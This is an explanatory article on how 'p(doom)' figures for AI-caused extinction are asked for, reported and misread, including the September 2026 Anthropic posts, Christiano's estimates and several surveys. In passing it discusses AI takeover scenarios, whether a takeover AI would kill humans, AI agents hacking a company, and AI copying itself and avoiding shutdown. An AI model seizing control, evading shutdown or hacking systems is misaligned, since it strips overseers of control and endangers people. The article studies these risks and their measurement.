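# Asking people whether they expect AI to kill everyone, and how asking for a probability can mislead

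## How the question came to be asked

For some years researchers, journalists and pollsters have asked people how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction, often requesting a percentage. People who work on AI safety have nicknamed the answer p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI leads to a disastrous outcome, often but not always the death of everyone. Few people outside AI safety knew that anyone asked for these probabilities until September 2026, when two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted warnings on X within a day of each other.

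The first was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model gains its basic abilities. On Tuesday, September 8, he announced that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.) He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He gave no percentage. In the extracts printed in the Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he complained that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, while he hears the same people express fear in private. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic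 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* reports that he later narrowed the claim, calling the risk from present models minimal and saying that he worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve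 themselves. The Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the figure was his own and not the company's.

The two posts are easy to confuse, but they make different claims. Coxon described what other people believe, used the word "could", and set a deadline of about 2030. Hubinger gave his own estimate, with a deadline in 2036. His number is a lower limit, so someone who thinks 12% and someone who thinks 70% can both truthfully write ">10%".

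Much of this got lost within days. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gives his deadline as 2030, which more than doubles the yearly risk implied by the same 10%. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade", though the article itself has it right. In Canada, L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credits the 10% to Coxon. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combines a probability with "could". Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will.

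Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), though X counts views, and one person can account for several. The count had reached 171 million by the middle of the month, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, gives 6.1 million views for a nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, and the celebrity site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Pollsters soon asked the public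 about it.

Nobody really knows why this post drew so much attention when the earlier ones had not. Coxon told CNN that he had drafted the thread in advance, revised it several times with a friend and hoped it would go a little viral, but had asked only about ten people to share it. Lichtenberg points to Hubinger's support, which two other Anthropic safety researchers echoed, and to how quickly politicians of both parties responded. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* suggests other possible reasons, including AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem and the summer's news that AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, but doesn't settle on one. AI researchers had already been reporting the belief itself in surveys for years.

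### How the press explained the figure

Reporters now had to explain to a general audience what it means when a scientist gives a probability of human extinction. The most useful attempt came from Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios wrote that AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. Inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. In ordinary life, almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe. It concluded that people outside the labs were hearing the researchers' estimates as a safety alarm.

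The comparison gets the stakes right, but it implies evidence that Hubinger didn't have. An aircraft maker has records of flights and crashes, and a listener will assume that a figure from its head of safety rests on them. The "dialect" reading can mislead the other way, by suggesting that researchers don't quite mean what they say, but Hubinger wrote that they "really do earnestly" believe it.

Other writers objected directly to the lack of records behind these estimates. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, as saying that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling." Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worried that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear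 "10%" from a head of alignment science and take it for an expert estimate. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* expresses bafflement at the practice and describes researchers introducing themselves as an "under 10% guy" or an "over 10% guy". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked, with some sarcasm, why one shouldn't just make up a number and give it a name.

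Hubinger volunteered the number that prompted these reactions. The episode revived an older dispute about whether anyone should ask for such numbers. Normal Tech republished its 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because, it said, talk of p(doom) was now driving public debate to an unprecedented degree.

### Where the term came from

In mathematics, P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. Somebody replaced the A with "doom", apparently as a joke. Tim Tyler, a commenter on internet forums about AI, says he began using the expression in about 2009, and it appears in a comment he left on the forum LessWrong in 2010. He argued there that an organisation that asks for your money to save the world is a bad source for p(DOOM), because it gains by exaggerating. Other readers voted the comment down. Sixteen years later, weeks before Anthropic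 was due to sell shares to the public, many people said much the same about Hubinger's post, which Axios found was widely described as either a communications blunder or fear marketing.

Tyler's account fits the one in L'Express, which cites a 2023 New York Times article that traces the term to a programmer in Boston in 2009. L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could destroy humanity, with popularising the term. The next known written use is from late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in one of a series of dialogues organised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Shah may have coined it independently or picked it up from colleagues. The term spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and from 2023 "what's your p(doom)?" was a stock question in interviews and at parties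 in the field. The online debate show Doom Debates made it a regular segment.

"Doom" has never had a fixed meaning. Some people mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

### Credence, calibration, median and mean

Hubinger's 10% is a *credence*: a measure of how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence of 0 means certainty that the thing is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.1 is the same as 10%. Credences in a thing and in its opposite should add up to 1, so anyone who gives extinction 10% is thereby giving 90% to its not happening. The traditional way to pin a credence down is with a bet. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.1 should think £10 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. (The device works badly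 for extinction, since nobody could collect.)

A credence is a person's degree of belief, and it depends on what that person knows. Two people can look at the same AI system and hold different credences without either having made a measurement error. An aircraft's crash rate differs mainly in that anyone with the records can compute it.

Credences can still be good or bad, and one test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. If it rains on four in ten of those days, 40% would have been a better forecast. The test needs many forecasts with known results, so it can't be applied to a single forecast. Human extinction suits this test badly because it can happen at most once. As Gold points out, nobody has observed an extinction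 caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. If everyone is alive in September 2036, that will not show that Hubinger was wrong, because a person who says 11%, or 30%, also thinks survival is more likely. A researcher's calibration on other questions can be checked, but it is debatable how much that shows about their calibration on this one.

When many people give probabilities, someone has to summarize them in a single figure, and the choice of method matters more here than in most surveys. The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five researchers answer 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 20%. If the most worried researcher changes their answer to 95%, the mean rises to 27% and the median stays at 10%.

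Real answers have this lopsided shape. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a survey in which a quarter of AI researchers put extinction or extreme disempowerment (people losing control of their future for good, even if they survive) at 1% or less. The median answer was 10%, and another quarter gave 25% or more, with answers running up to 100%. High answers like these pull the mean well above the median. Noahpinion reports such a gap from a large survey, with a median of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording, and a mean of 15% to 20%. Both figures are correct, but a headline that "AI researchers see a 20% chance of doom" describes the mean, and most of the researchers gave a lower number.

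### From the question to the listener

Asking people about extinction involves four steps: the asker names an outcome, the person asked consults their belief about it, then expresses that belief in an answer, and a listener draws a conclusion. In September 2026, problems arose at each step.

The outcome being estimated was the first thing to shift. Axios reported Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg reported the same range as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe", which many people might survive. Axios also printed a 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, next to Hubinger's figure for everyone dying, although Amodei was estimating the chance of things going "really, really badly".

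At the second step, the person may consult an *outright belief*, which means simply thinking that something will or won't happen, without assigning it a probability. The belief may also assume that AI companies will carry on as they are, or it may allow for governments stepping in, and the person's answer seldom makes clear which.

People with the same view can also word it differently. Coxon chose "could" and Hubinger chose ">10%", but someone with exactly Hubinger's view might have said "probably not", which would have made a very different headline. Listeners will then draw different conclusions from the same 10%, depending on whether they take it as a measured failure rate or as a way of saying "I don't know".

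It also matters what the asker wanted to know. Some askers want to know what the person expects to happen, some want to know how much risk the person sees, and some want the reasons. Seeing a risk differs from expecting the outcome, since people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down. One question rarely gets all three answers. Hubinger's post is fairly informative about risk and gives part of a reason, the lack of a plan for superintelligence, but it leaves open whether he expects humanity to survive the decade. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, stated an expectation instead. In the words that Axios quoted, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and in that case "most people could die". The quoted words include a condition and a reason, but they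 don't show how likely he thinks the condition is to be met, and so how much danger he thinks everyone is in.

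## Which outcome, and by when

Christiano ran into this problem in April 2023, when he told the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. In the same interview he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Some listeners misread the figures, so he wrote a post that gave a separate estimate for each event.

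"Doom" can cover at least five events:

- every human dies;
- most humans die, and some survive;
- AI takes over and leaves people alive;
- humanity survives but is disempowered for good, by AI or by some other route such as a permanent dictatorship;
- the future loses most of the value it could have had.

The last is close to what the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On some readings, the term includes a future where everyone lives comfortably but nobody ever settles beyond the solar system.

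Some of these events contain others, which limits their probabilities. Everyone dying is one way for most people to die, so it can't be more likely than most people dying. Extinction and permanent disempowerment both destroy humanity's long-term potential, so the probability of losing that potential must be at least as high as the probability of either. Takeover and mass death overlap, but neither contains the other. AI systems could take over and spare people, and a war fought with new weapons could kill most people without any AI taking control.

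### Christiano's separate estimates

Christiano's figures take into account the efforts people will make to prevent disaster. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The last column shows a headline a reporter could have written from each figure.

| Event | Estimate | Time limit | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% | Before human mental work is basically obsolete | "15% chance we build AI that takes over" |
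| Any AI takeover, including by AI that other AI builds | 22% | None stated, but nearly all the risk falls within ten years of powerful AI | "One-in-five risk of AI takeover" |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% | Ten years after powerful AI | "11% chance AI takes over and kills most of us" |
| Most humans die, from any cause | 20% | Ten years after powerful AI | "One-in-five chance most people die" |
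| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | 46% | Ten years after powerful AI | "Near-even odds that humanity ruins its future" |

The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. Outcomes in which most people die account for 20 of those 46 percentage points. In the other 26, more than half of the total, most people are still alive.

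None of the numbers in Christiano's list is a probability of human extinction. When a reader asked whether "dying" meant literally everyone, Christiano answered that by "most" he meant more than half of humanity. In one step of the sum he had treated mass death and extinction as about equally likely, which he admitted was imprecise.

He also warned that his figures were imprecise. He said they had half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The difference between his 20% and his 22% therefore means very little. His answers range from 11% to 46% mostly because they refer to different events.

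Whether the distinctions matter depends partly on what an AI that took over would do to people. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that most people would survive a takeover, because an AI that cared about humans even slightly could keep them alive with a tiny share of its resources. Others reply that an AI only a little stronger than humanity would have good reason to kill people while taking power, since they could launch missiles or build a rival AI. They add that an AI with a slight interest in humans might change them into something they would hate to become. Someone convinced by these replies will give takeover and extinction nearly the same probability and may see no point in separating them.

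A broad category can also be useful. Christiano wrote that it matters whether the chance of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it makes little difference to what he works on, because a world run by AI systems that don't care much about humans looks bad for humans anyway. The takeover figure may be enough for someone choosing a research topic, but a parent who asks whether their children will live to grow up needs a different figure.

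### What other people mean by it

*Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists meanings of "p(doom)" that differ mainly in their dates and conditions. One person may mean that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, and another within 80 to 200. Others mean that we die shortly after someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. King says there are about ten more meanings. According to him, the podcaster Lex Fridman counts AI killing us at any time in the indefinite future, and many people include nuclear war and climate change.

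King complains that people disagree about each version of the question for a different reason. Someone who doubts that present methods can produce AGI will give a low probability of AI killing everyone within ten years. The same person may think superintelligence would almost certainly kill us, and so give a very high probability when asked to assume that someone builds it. That person and someone who expects AGI soon but thinks it easy to control may report the same p(doom), even though they disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be.

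A reader of King's essay described the reverse case, in which people agree without noticing. Alice and Bob both think disempowerment is very likely and extinction is unlikely. Alice counts disempowerment as doom, so she puts the chance of doom at 90%. Bob takes doom to mean that everyone dies, so he says 5%, and he adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob sees little danger of disempowerment, but he puts it at 95% and accepts it for the sake of progress. They disagree about whether progress is worth disempowerment, but they never discuss that.

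People who regularly use the word "doom" disagree about which outcomes it covers. An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers follow AI risk closely, asked for the mildest scenario that the reader would still call doom. The scale ran from mass suffering and extinction, through an AI that keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever, to a world where everyone is much better off but inequality has grown. Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom, although writers on existential risk generally class it as an existential catastrophe. One participant put disempowerment without mass death at 60% and catastrophe much lower, so that person's p(doom) depends almost entirely on the definition. A poll of 21 volunteers can't show how common each definition is.

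The broadest outcome on the list also causes confusion. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable overall than it might have been, the first because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and the second because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

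Neither question mentioned anyone dying, so it would be misleading to report the 30% figure as AI researchers' estimate of the chance of doom. Several respondents weren't sure what they were estimating. One said the wording could describe either a destroyed world or a wonderful future that could have been drastically better still, and answered 20% to both questions as a compromise. Another gave 50% for AI systems not doing what people intended, but said a narrower reading would lower that to about 15%, because a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI might also fall far short of what was possible. The survey doesn't show how many respondents expected people to die. It is decent evidence that many people in this small field saw a serious risk in 2021, although the response rate was 38% and worried people may have been more likely to reply.

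Bensinger's questions had no deadline either. A reader compared the results with about fifteen earlier estimates by other people and found that they ranked roughly fourth highest. One possible explanation was that many of the earlier estimates covered only the next hundred years or so.

### What a deadline does to the number

Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% every year. The chance of surviving one year is 0.99, and the chance of surviving *n* years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of extinction within *n* years is what remains:

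P(extinction within *n* years) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 9.6% over ten years and about 63% over a hundred. The hundred-year total is below 100% because each year's 1% applies only if people have survived the years before. Someone who says "10% this decade" and someone who says "63% this century" may therefore hold the same view. Over an indefinite future, the total approaches 100% for any constant yearly risk, however small, so Fridman's version of the question can get a very high answer from someone who sees hardly any danger this year.

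A constant rate makes some sense for asteroids, but the yearly risk from AI may change over time. AI systems too weak to overpower humanity pose almost no risk of a takeover, so the risk may stay close to zero for a while and then jump. It may fall later if people learn to make powerful AI reliably safe. Christiano's 2023 estimates follow this pattern, with nearly all the takeover risk in the ten years after powerful AI arrives. The table compares a constant risk with a made-up example of a short dangerous period.

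| Yearly risk | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 3.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| None for three years, 5% a year for the next four, then none | 0% | 18.5% | 18.5% |

The deadline determines which of these two views is more pessimistic. The constant view gives a higher probability at three years and at a hundred, but a lower one at ten.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects the estimate for a century. Suppose you think it equally likely that AI poses no risk or a 2% risk every year. Your estimate for the first year is 1%, the same as if the risk were a constant 1% a year. But your estimate for the century is about 43% instead of 63%, because each year that people survive is some evidence that there was never any risk.

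Christiano's newer figures imply that the yearly risk will rise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the danger as a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would come to only 11.5% over three years, so the second and third years must average nearly 6% each to reach 15%.

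Christiano was more worried when he gave the 15% figure than when he gave 22% for takeover in 2023. The new figure is lower because it covers only three years, while the old one covered all the years in which a takeover might happen. In a lecture two months after giving the new figure, printed in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that "much of the risk is further out".

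Some time limits are counted from an event instead of from today. "Within ten years of powerful AI" depends on when powerful AI arrives, which may be 2028 or 2060, so a reader can't compare it with Hubinger's "within the next decade" without knowing when the speaker expects powerful AI.

### Why defining the word is often not enough

People can say what they mean by doom when they give a number, and this works well in writing. Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, listed his estimates after somebody had misinterpreted him, and defined his terms as he went. He defines a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate humans. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees an "additional 30% chance" that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other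 way. Since the 30% applies only to the remaining 80%, it adds 24 percentage points, for a total of 44%, but a reader who sees "additional" might add 20 and 30 and report 50%. He gives rough dates too, with the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s in the scenario he finds most likely, so much of his 20% falls after Hubinger's decade has ended.

Readers are more likely to miss a definition when it appears far from the number it applies to. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a discussion of an interview with Shah, a reader searched the transcript to find out which risks his optimistic 90% covered and was still unsure. Someone replied that a note near the beginning explained it. A newspaper reader has much less to go on than someone searching the transcript.

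Reporters treated the two figures from the Bankless interview differently. Christiano had named the outcome, takeover and deaths, when he gave the 10% to 20%, and Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, kept it even in the headline. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the upper end of the range and called the outcome an "apocalypse", but quoted his full sentence underneath. The 50-50 figure came with only the word "doom". When Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, reporters used that figure. SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated it, and Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* reproduced an Ars Technica report that described him as predicting "a 50 percent chance AI development could end in 'doom'". The coverage left out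 the figure's starting point, human-level AI. By then, his post breaking doom down into separate events had been online for a year.

The pattern fits King's advice to drop the word and name the event, though reporters may have just preferred the bigger number. A quotation is usually one sentence long, so an event named in the same sentence as the number has a fair chance of being quoted with it.

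A forecast can be misreported even when the speaker defines the outcome. Christiano began his November lecture by defining takeover, and he treated deaths as a separate and uncertain consequence. He then said that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover something like a coin flip. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who largely shares his concern, summarized this view in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) as a 50% chance that "things end disastrously". The Turkish technology site Webtekno, in *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026), correctly reported the coin flip as the chance of AI seizing control, but one paragraph later described it as the risk of humanity's complete destruction.

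## What the question assumes people will do

Christiano's coin flip was about a world in which people build AI in the fastest and easiest way. It didn't cover how likely they are to do that, so someone who expects people to be more careful could agree with him and still expect no takeover. Most forecasts about AI also depend on what governments, companies and researchers do next. If people are asked only for "the probability", each person has to make their own assumptions about what these groups will do.

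A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event, assuming that another event happens. P(A|B) means "the probability of A given B". Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100 and your bus is late on 18 of those 30. Then P(late|rain) is 18/30, or 0.6, however often the bus is late on dry days.

An *overall probability* brings the dry days back in. It weighs every course events might take, including what people do to prevent the outcome. If D is a disaster and S is anything that may or may not happen first, then

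P(D) = P(D|S)P(S) + P(D|not S)P(not S)

P(D|S)P(S) is the part of the risk that comes from futures with S in them, and the rest comes from futures without it.

### Two people who both say 20%

Let D be everyone dying because of AI, and let S be somebody building superintelligence soon with present methods. For simplicity, suppose that Maya and Tom both see no risk of D if S doesn't happen. Maya thinks this kind of superintelligence would probably kill everyone, with P(D|S) = 0.8, but she gives only a 0.25 chance that anyone builds it. Tom is almost certain that someone will, so his P(S) rounds to 1, but he puts P(D|S) at 0.2.

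Maya: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.2

Tom: 0.2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.2

Both would tell an interviewer 20%. The table shows how their answers would change in three situations.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability now | 20% | 20% |
| If the chance of anyone building it falls by 10 percentage points | 12% | 18% |
| If the danger from building it falls by 10 percentage points | 17.5% | 10% |
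| If a company is certain to finish building it next month | 80% | 20% |

Maya gains more from a treaty that makes building superintelligence a little less likely, and Tom gains more from research that makes it a little safer. This difference depends partly on how hard each change is to make, since halving either factor would halve the risk for both of them. But however hard those changes are, the news in the last row would terrify Maya and leave Tom no more worried than before.

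Some people give a low p(doom) because they think superintelligence would be so dangerous that humanity is bound to stop before building it. Someone who hears only the number may take it as a reason to relax, even though the estimate depends on people taking the danger seriously enough to stop.

A LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, suggests asking for both the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques and the overall chance. The difference would reflect how competently the person expects humanity to behave. One reader objected that developers will be using other techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the first figure may greatly overstate the risk. The same reader expected endless confusion, with one person quoting the first figure and the next mistaking it for an overall forecast. Webtekno and Mowshowitz did roughly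 this with Christiano's coin flip.

The question also involves assumptions about human actions unrelated to AI. The blog post *There Are Such Things As Bad Questions* points out that anyone who gives a 99.9% chance of doom from AI leaves at most 0.1% for every other outcome. That 0.1% has to include the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ruins civilisation first, leaving nobody to build the AI.

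### Nielsen's objection to a single figure

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks that superintelligence could destroy humanity and that people should take the danger very seriously, but he won't give a p(doom). In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he writes, "The outcomes humanity gets depend on choices we can make." He thinks some choices would make doom almost inevitable within decades and others would make it extremely unlikely, so he finds a single probability "badly misleading". He had begun to hear people at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically, as though their own decisions didn't affect the outcome. He calls p(doom) a conceptual hazard, meaning an idea that can lead people into mistakes just by being used.

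In an online discussion of the essay, one reader put the chance that any human will be alive in a hundred years at 7%, but at 98% if all AI research magically stopped or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute magically gained control of it. The reader asked whether giving these two numbers was also badly misleading.

It's a good reply. The 7% takes people's choices into account, and the 98% shows how much the reader thinks one choice matters. Together they imply that the reader thinks humanity could save itself but almost certainly won't. Let *h* be the reader's probability that humanity really does bring about a halt as effective as the magical one. Those futures alone contribute 0.98*h* to the chance of survival, and the total is only 0.07, so *h* can't be more than about 7%.

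Another participant told the reader that the statement wasn't misleading, because it included a date and a view of what would help. This participant thought the trouble with p(doom) was that people leave those details out, and proposed replacing the number with two plus or minus signs, one for whether we have plenty of time and one for whether AI is easy to align. That would be quick to say, but it wouldn't distinguish 7% from 40%.

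The exchange shows that a probability can allow for human choices without treating them as irrelevant. But the reader needed two numbers to do this, and Nielsen objected to giving a single number.

### Forecasting something you can influence

Some critics go further than Nielsen and argue that nobody can meaningfully hold a probability about something they can influence. An easy counterexample is a person typing alone in a quiet room, who can say there's almost no chance that they'll say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, although they could say it whenever they liked. The critics reply that this forecast is accurate only because the person has already decided to keep quiet. They argue that someone who is still deciding should ask what they want to do, and that a forecast can distract them from the fact that the choice is theirs.

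In any case, few people have much control over whether humanity goes extinct. One critic of p(doom) used to tell people that it made no sense to give a probability that depends on your own actions. When they asked whether he really thought he could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percentage points, he admitted that this was a pretty good reply. Another participant in the debate thought the chance would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and the worst he could personally do, so an estimate that ignored his own future conduct would hardly differ from one that included it.

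The reply is that people's choices are linked. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a treaty is in much the same position as thousands of others with the same information and similar reasons, and they will tend to decide alike. People vote for a similar reason, though a single vote almost never settles an election. People disagree about how strong these links are, and a person can't make others act just by acting. But it seems right that a group can have a large influence even when each member's is tiny. An AI researcher may be correct that nothing they do alone will change the odds much, even though AI researchers as a group can change them.

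The reply that one person has little influence also works less well for the people Nielsen was complaining about. The head of a leading AI company decides how fast the company goes and affects how fast its rivals go. When that person gives a p(doom), the figure depends noticeably on what they expect to do themselves, and a listener may reasonably ask what they intend to do about the risk.

Another worry is that stating a probability could make the outcome more likely. Suppose you tell your spouse that you see an 8% chance of divorce within five years. The figure may be realistic, even low, but your spouse could take it as a sign that you have stopped trying, and become less committed too. Similarly, a government that says its rivals will never slow down gives them a reason to think it won't slow down either. The critic who offers the marriage example recommends adding a condition such as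 "if we keep going down this path".

The condition shows that people can change course, but not whether the speaker thinks they will. Defenders of p(doom) compare it to asking during a war whether our side will win, or at the start of an epidemic whether the hospitals will cope. Both results depend greatly on what people do, and citizens still want an answer. The captain of a school football team facing professionals should try everything to win, but would be foolish to expect to. It's plausible that many listeners confuse expecting defeat with accepting it, but both sides argue from examples like these rather than from experiments.

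### A survey that stated its assumption

On March 11, 2026, people attending a public book talk at Harvard answered a version of the question that included a condition. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author, with Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

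They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording they took from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. They added a sentence in brackets: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

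About 180 people attended the talk, and 89 answered both before and after it. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, which the researchers calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. Newcomers changed their answers the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their answer and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

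The researchers warn that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with a provocative title and might have felt pressure to agree with the case they had just heard, and that ten experts are too few to support a conclusion. They also say that the "unimpeded" condition may have pushed the answers up. In the 2023 survey, which had no such condition, the median answer to the original question was 5%. But the two groups differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't show how much the condition contributed. Finding out would require giving each wording to a randomly chosen half of the same audience.

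A high answer to the Harvard question is also weak evidence of what the person expects to happen. Suppose someone answers 70%, thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will step in, and puts the risk at 10% if they do. That person's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 40%. The paper's abstract shows how easily the condition gets lost. Its first sentence mentions "unimpeded AI development", but the next gives 70% as the median estimate of "existential risk from advanced AI" without repeating the condition.

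The condition is also vague. "Largely unimpeded" might allow existing safety laws or rule them out. The sentence mentions only outside intervention, so one respondent could imagine companies racing ahead recklessly while another imagines them pausing voluntarily.

### Which events would change people's minds

An interviewer doesn't have to choose the condition in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out which conditions mattered to people who disagreed. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. The worried group worked a median of 31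 hours, and the sceptics 80.

Both groups estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

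The participants looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would shift their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points).

The formula for overall probability helps explain why even a good crux has so little effect. In the institute's example, a worried participant at 25% sees a 20% chance of some event. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results must average to the present forecast: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The large drop has only a 20% chance of happening, and the other 80% of the time the forecast would move by less than five points.

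The groups' main disagreements included what people will do about AI, how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The worried participants expected society to respond less adequately. Six of them lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. That reason doesn't imply that they had come to think AI itself was less dangerous, but someone who saw only their overall probabilities couldn't tell whether they had changed their minds about AI or about society's response.

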